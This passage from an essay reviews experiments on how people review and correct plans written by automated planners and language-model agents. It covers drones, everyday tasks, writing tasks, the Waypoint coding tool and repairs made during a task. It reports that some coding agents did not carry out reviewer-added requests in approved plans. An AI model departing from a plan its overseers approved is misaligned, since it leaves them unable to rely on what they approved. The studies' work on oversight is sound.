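The constraints raised the expected score by an average of 10.2%. They improved the plan in 135 of 144 cases and made it strictly worse in only one, where the participant had misunderstood the update. But with the armed vessel and the low fuel, the new plans still missed about two-thirds or more of the possible gain. The participants could have found the best plan only by luck, since they didn't know the scoring rules or many of the probabilities.

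In the fog task, the participants' constraints led to better plans than the ones they made themselves. Many participants sent a drone to take its photograph from a square outside the fog, which left it three squares from the site it had to visit next. Their constraints only ruled out photographs in certain squares, so the planner could choose a different square, and it found one from which the drone could reach the site in a single move.

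In the task with the armed vessel, by contrast, replanning did significantly worse than the participants' own plans, because the constraints didn't control the drones as the participants had intended. Participants never saw the new plans, and Singh and colleagues believe the participants would have corrected their constraints if they had. Seeing the new plans would make them reviewers again, but with an easier job, because they could check whether the new plan did the particular thing they had asked for.

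Both results come from leaving the planner some freedom. Of the 144 responses, 112 described a property the plan should have, and 32 gave explicit commands, such as moving a particular drone to a particular square. Participants described properties more often in the later tasks, and the planner's plans then differed more from the ones participants had in mind. The researchers worry that these differences could reduce people's trust, even when the new plan is better.

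This is good evidence that people can often use a missing constraint once they know about it. It doesn't show how often they would notice one, because every participant read about the problem just before responding. Every original plan was also flawed, so the experiment couldn't measure false rejections.

The method was also too slow for a crew with a fire on board. The researchers needed about half an hour to translate each participant's six responses, and the planner took more than five minutes on average to replan around the headwinds.

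### What changes when the planner is a language model

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents first write a plan in prose and wait for the user to approve it. The user can add a constraint by typing a sentence such as "the bridge is shut", without anyone having to translate it into logic.

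Such an agent's omissions are harder to predict. The flight-planning route finder always accounted for forecast turbulence and never for errors in the forecast, so a pilot could learn its limits once. A language model has no fixed list of factors. It was trained on text about bridge closures, fog and thunderstorms, and might account for any of them in one plan and leave it out of the next. A reviewer who has seen an agent check for closures ten times can't be sure that it will do so again.

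However, the agent can correct its omissions by looking up whether the bridge is open or asking the user, neither of which the route finder could do. How much this helps depends on whether the agent checks when it should, and on what users do with the plans it gives them.

### Reviewing an assistant's plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, recruited 248 people online to supervise an agent doing six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps, then turned each main step into an action, such as making a payment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither.

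Three of the six plans were imperfect. For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table combines the two groups who couldn't edit plans (127 people) and converts the published averages into the share who distrusted each plan. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when participants could change neither the plan nor its actions.

| Task | Plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct result without help |
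|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Imperfect | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Imperfect | 16% | 78% |
| Television repair | Imperfect | 6% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | Good | 5% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Good | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted about 13% of the imperfect plans and about 13% of the good ones. If distrusting a plan counts as rejecting it, *d′* is about zero, so as a group they were no better than chance at telling imperfect plans from good ones.

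This comparison is rough because the good and imperfect plans were for different tasks, and the researchers chose the tasks so that all the imperfect plans were for ones that people considered riskier. Trusting an imperfect plan also wasn't always a mistake, since the credit card payment usually went through anyway.

The currency exchange is the clearest test. The agent could carry out only one action for each main step, but its plan put both exchanges in the same step, so it always missed one if the plan went unedited. About 84% of these participants trusted the plan, even though the tutorial had explained the rule they needed to find the fault. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look trustworthy. One participant said, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

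Letting people edit the plans didn't help them judge which to trust. It did help a few people repair the currency plan, and the agent's success rate on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged good plans. When the agent then worked without supervision, its success rate at changing the alarm was 95% with the original plan and 75% with plans that participants could edit. Editing was also more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plan.

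Correcting the agent while it worked was somewhat more useful. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the agent's actions. While the agent worked, they could compare a specific itinerary with the request, whereas the plan had only described choosing one.

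The faults in these plans were mistakes in format or detail that participants could find by reading carefully. None was an unmodeled constraint that only an experienced person would know. The results suggest that people don't read plans closely, but they don't measure what experts contribute. A newer agent would make fewer of these mistakes, so its users would have less reason to look for them.

### Asking reviewers to name the assumptions

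People might review a plan more carefully if they had to answer a question about it first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed plans for writing tasks. Each plan was shown with a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The researchers counted an error as caught if the participant identified it in written feedback.

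Before giving feedback, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to identify the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

People who named assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant (*p* = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions over asking what-if questions, but it is unclear whether either is better than no exercise. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

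A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, naming assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with doing no exercise. The four groups ranked in exactly the reverse order, and tasks with errors, which had been harder, now appeared easier. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had mistakenly modeled the odds of a wrong answer instead of a right one. Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and the benefit of naming assumptions is uncertain until someone resolves it.

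The exercise can also miss brittleness caused by steps left out of the plan, because it asks only about the assumptions behind steps that are in it. A driver who examines "cross the bridge" may well realize that it assumes the bridge is open. But if the plan should have included a call to the hospital to ask which entrance to use, the driver has no step to examine for that call.

### Constraints in someone's head

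Software developers now face this problem every day, because coding agents often propose a plan before they change a program. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with such plans. One described a plan that required connecting two systems. A network restriction made this impossible, but the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head", not in the code or documentation.

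These are unmodeled constraints, and they are a good reason to have a knowledgeable person approve the plan. But the interviews suggest that approval is often shallow. Six of the ten interviewees skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through with little review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it later. One said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because of repeated requests for confirmation.

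Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but paid less attention to whether its plan would work. A polished plan made it easy to forget to check this, because it didn't distinguish statements based on evidence from guesses.

Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint to make those guesses visible. It has the agent list the important assumptions behind its plan and label each one by its support, such as a particular file in the program, a named outside source or a test the agent will run later. The agent must also reread its finished plan for unstated assumptions. Another section of the plan records which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach.

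Unlike the lists of considered factors discussed in connection with transparency, that section includes some of what is missing. A developer who reads "I could not read the network team's wiki" knows where to look. But the agent can list only sources it knows about, so the developer gets no warning if the agent has never come across the wiki. The agent also won't list a constraint as an unread source if a colleague knows it but hasn't written it down.

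The researchers compared Waypoint with the ordinary planning modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen participants, mostly professional developers, each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary mode. The agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without further help.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
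| Questions, corrections and other comments | 83 | 54 |
| Comments that corrected or added required behavior | 15 | 7 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Reviewers' requests that the agent then carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

Participants did more with Waypoint, and more of their comments were about what the software should do. They felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions and more willing to let the agent proceed. But they did no better on a short quiz about the program and the plan, so their greater willingness may not have come from better understanding.

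The experiment doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people catch poor plans, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. All 32 programs passed every test of the requested features, and so did 16 that the agents wrote without a plan, so the tests couldn't show any benefit from reviewing. The tests also missed some failures. For example, one program passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

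None of the participants had worked on this program before, so they had little of the private knowledge that the interviews had identified as what agents lack. Waypoint's list of assumptions might be much more useful to someone who has maintained a program for five years and can immediately recognize a false assumption. The experiment would be worth repeating with such people, using some plans that violate an unwritten constraint and some that are sound.

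Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, a coding agent whose users approved 82% of its plans. Like the acceptance rate at Alaska Airlines, this figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch what a plan leaves out.

### Before and after something visibly fails

Approving a plan is a safeguard only if the agent then follows it, and developers don't always check that it did. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, some of whom used the plan this way to save effort when reviewing code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere. The habit is risky because agents using the ordinary planning mode in the Waypoint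 experiment failed to carry out seven of the 18 requests that reviewers had added to their plans.

People are better at noticing problems when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent and then check its finished work. The work was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check failed. When the checks didn't detect the defect, participants often missed it too, while remaining confident in their judgment.

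Some looked for problems but ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

A defect in a plan is always silent in this sense, because the plan has not run yet and so cannot have failed. Plan reviewers therefore face the situation that Dissanayake and colleagues found most difficult. But they have an advantage over people who check finished work, because a plan takes much less time to fix. A driver who spots the closed bridge before leaving saves 12 minutes compared with one who drives to the barrier.

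Some designers have concluded that people should be able to repair the plan while the agent is working. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Users can see and edit the agent's plan throughout, and a correction changes only the remaining steps. The agent alone failed 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When the researchers repeated those 26 with expert help, averaging about two corrections per task, the agent fully completed 17 and partly completed six.

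Some of the improvement could be luck, because an agent that fails a task once may succeed on a second attempt without help. A fairer comparison would have repeated the same 26 tasks with and without the expert. The experts also knew which tasks had gone wrong, so the result shows that people can repair many failures, but not how often they would notice them. Repairs during the work are useful only if the damage is reversible. A user can correct a wrong entry in a form before sending it, but can't recall a payment as easily.

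### When should the agent ask?

If an agent asks whether the bridge is open, the driver doesn't have to think of the bridge unprompted. Asking could matter a great deal, since the researchers' questions after the flight-planning experiment were enough to change two pilots' minds about the route between the Texas storms.

Too many questions would be a burden, so an agent needs some way to choose. The van driver's trip takes 12 minutes by the open bridge, 19 by the ring road, and 31 if the driver has to turn back at the barrier. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge is closed. If it doesn't ask, it should still choose the bridge, with an average time of

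0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 31 = 13.9 minutes.

If it asks and the driver knows the answer, it can choose the better route every time, and the average falls to

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 19 = 12.7 minutes.

The question saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if the driver can answer it in less time than that. If the chance of a closure is only 1%, the saving is about seven seconds, and the agent should probably not ask. An agent with twenty such questions would do better to ask none of them than to ask them all and train its user to press Enter without reading. The calculation changes if the patient at the hospital can't wait, because avoiding a rare delay could then justify many questions.

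Agents may ask too few questions. Felder and colleagues cite research finding that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave gaps in a request unresolved. Waypoint instructs its agent to ask the developer about choices it can't settle by reading the program, but the researchers tested the tool as a whole, so they can't say how much the questions contributed.

Before an agent can ask about the bridge, it also has to consider that the bridge might be closed. Nguyen and colleagues left the same problem to the designer, who had to list the uncertain conditions before the planner could account for them. A language model could probably suggest many conditions that no designer had written down, because its training text describes many things that can go wrong. It is less likely to suggest a condition specific to one place, such as a hospital moving its ambulance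 entrance on market days.

For those, the agent could ask a more general question, such as "Is there anything about this trip that I wouldn't know?" The agent can ask this without guessing the constraint, but the driver gets much less help remembering it.
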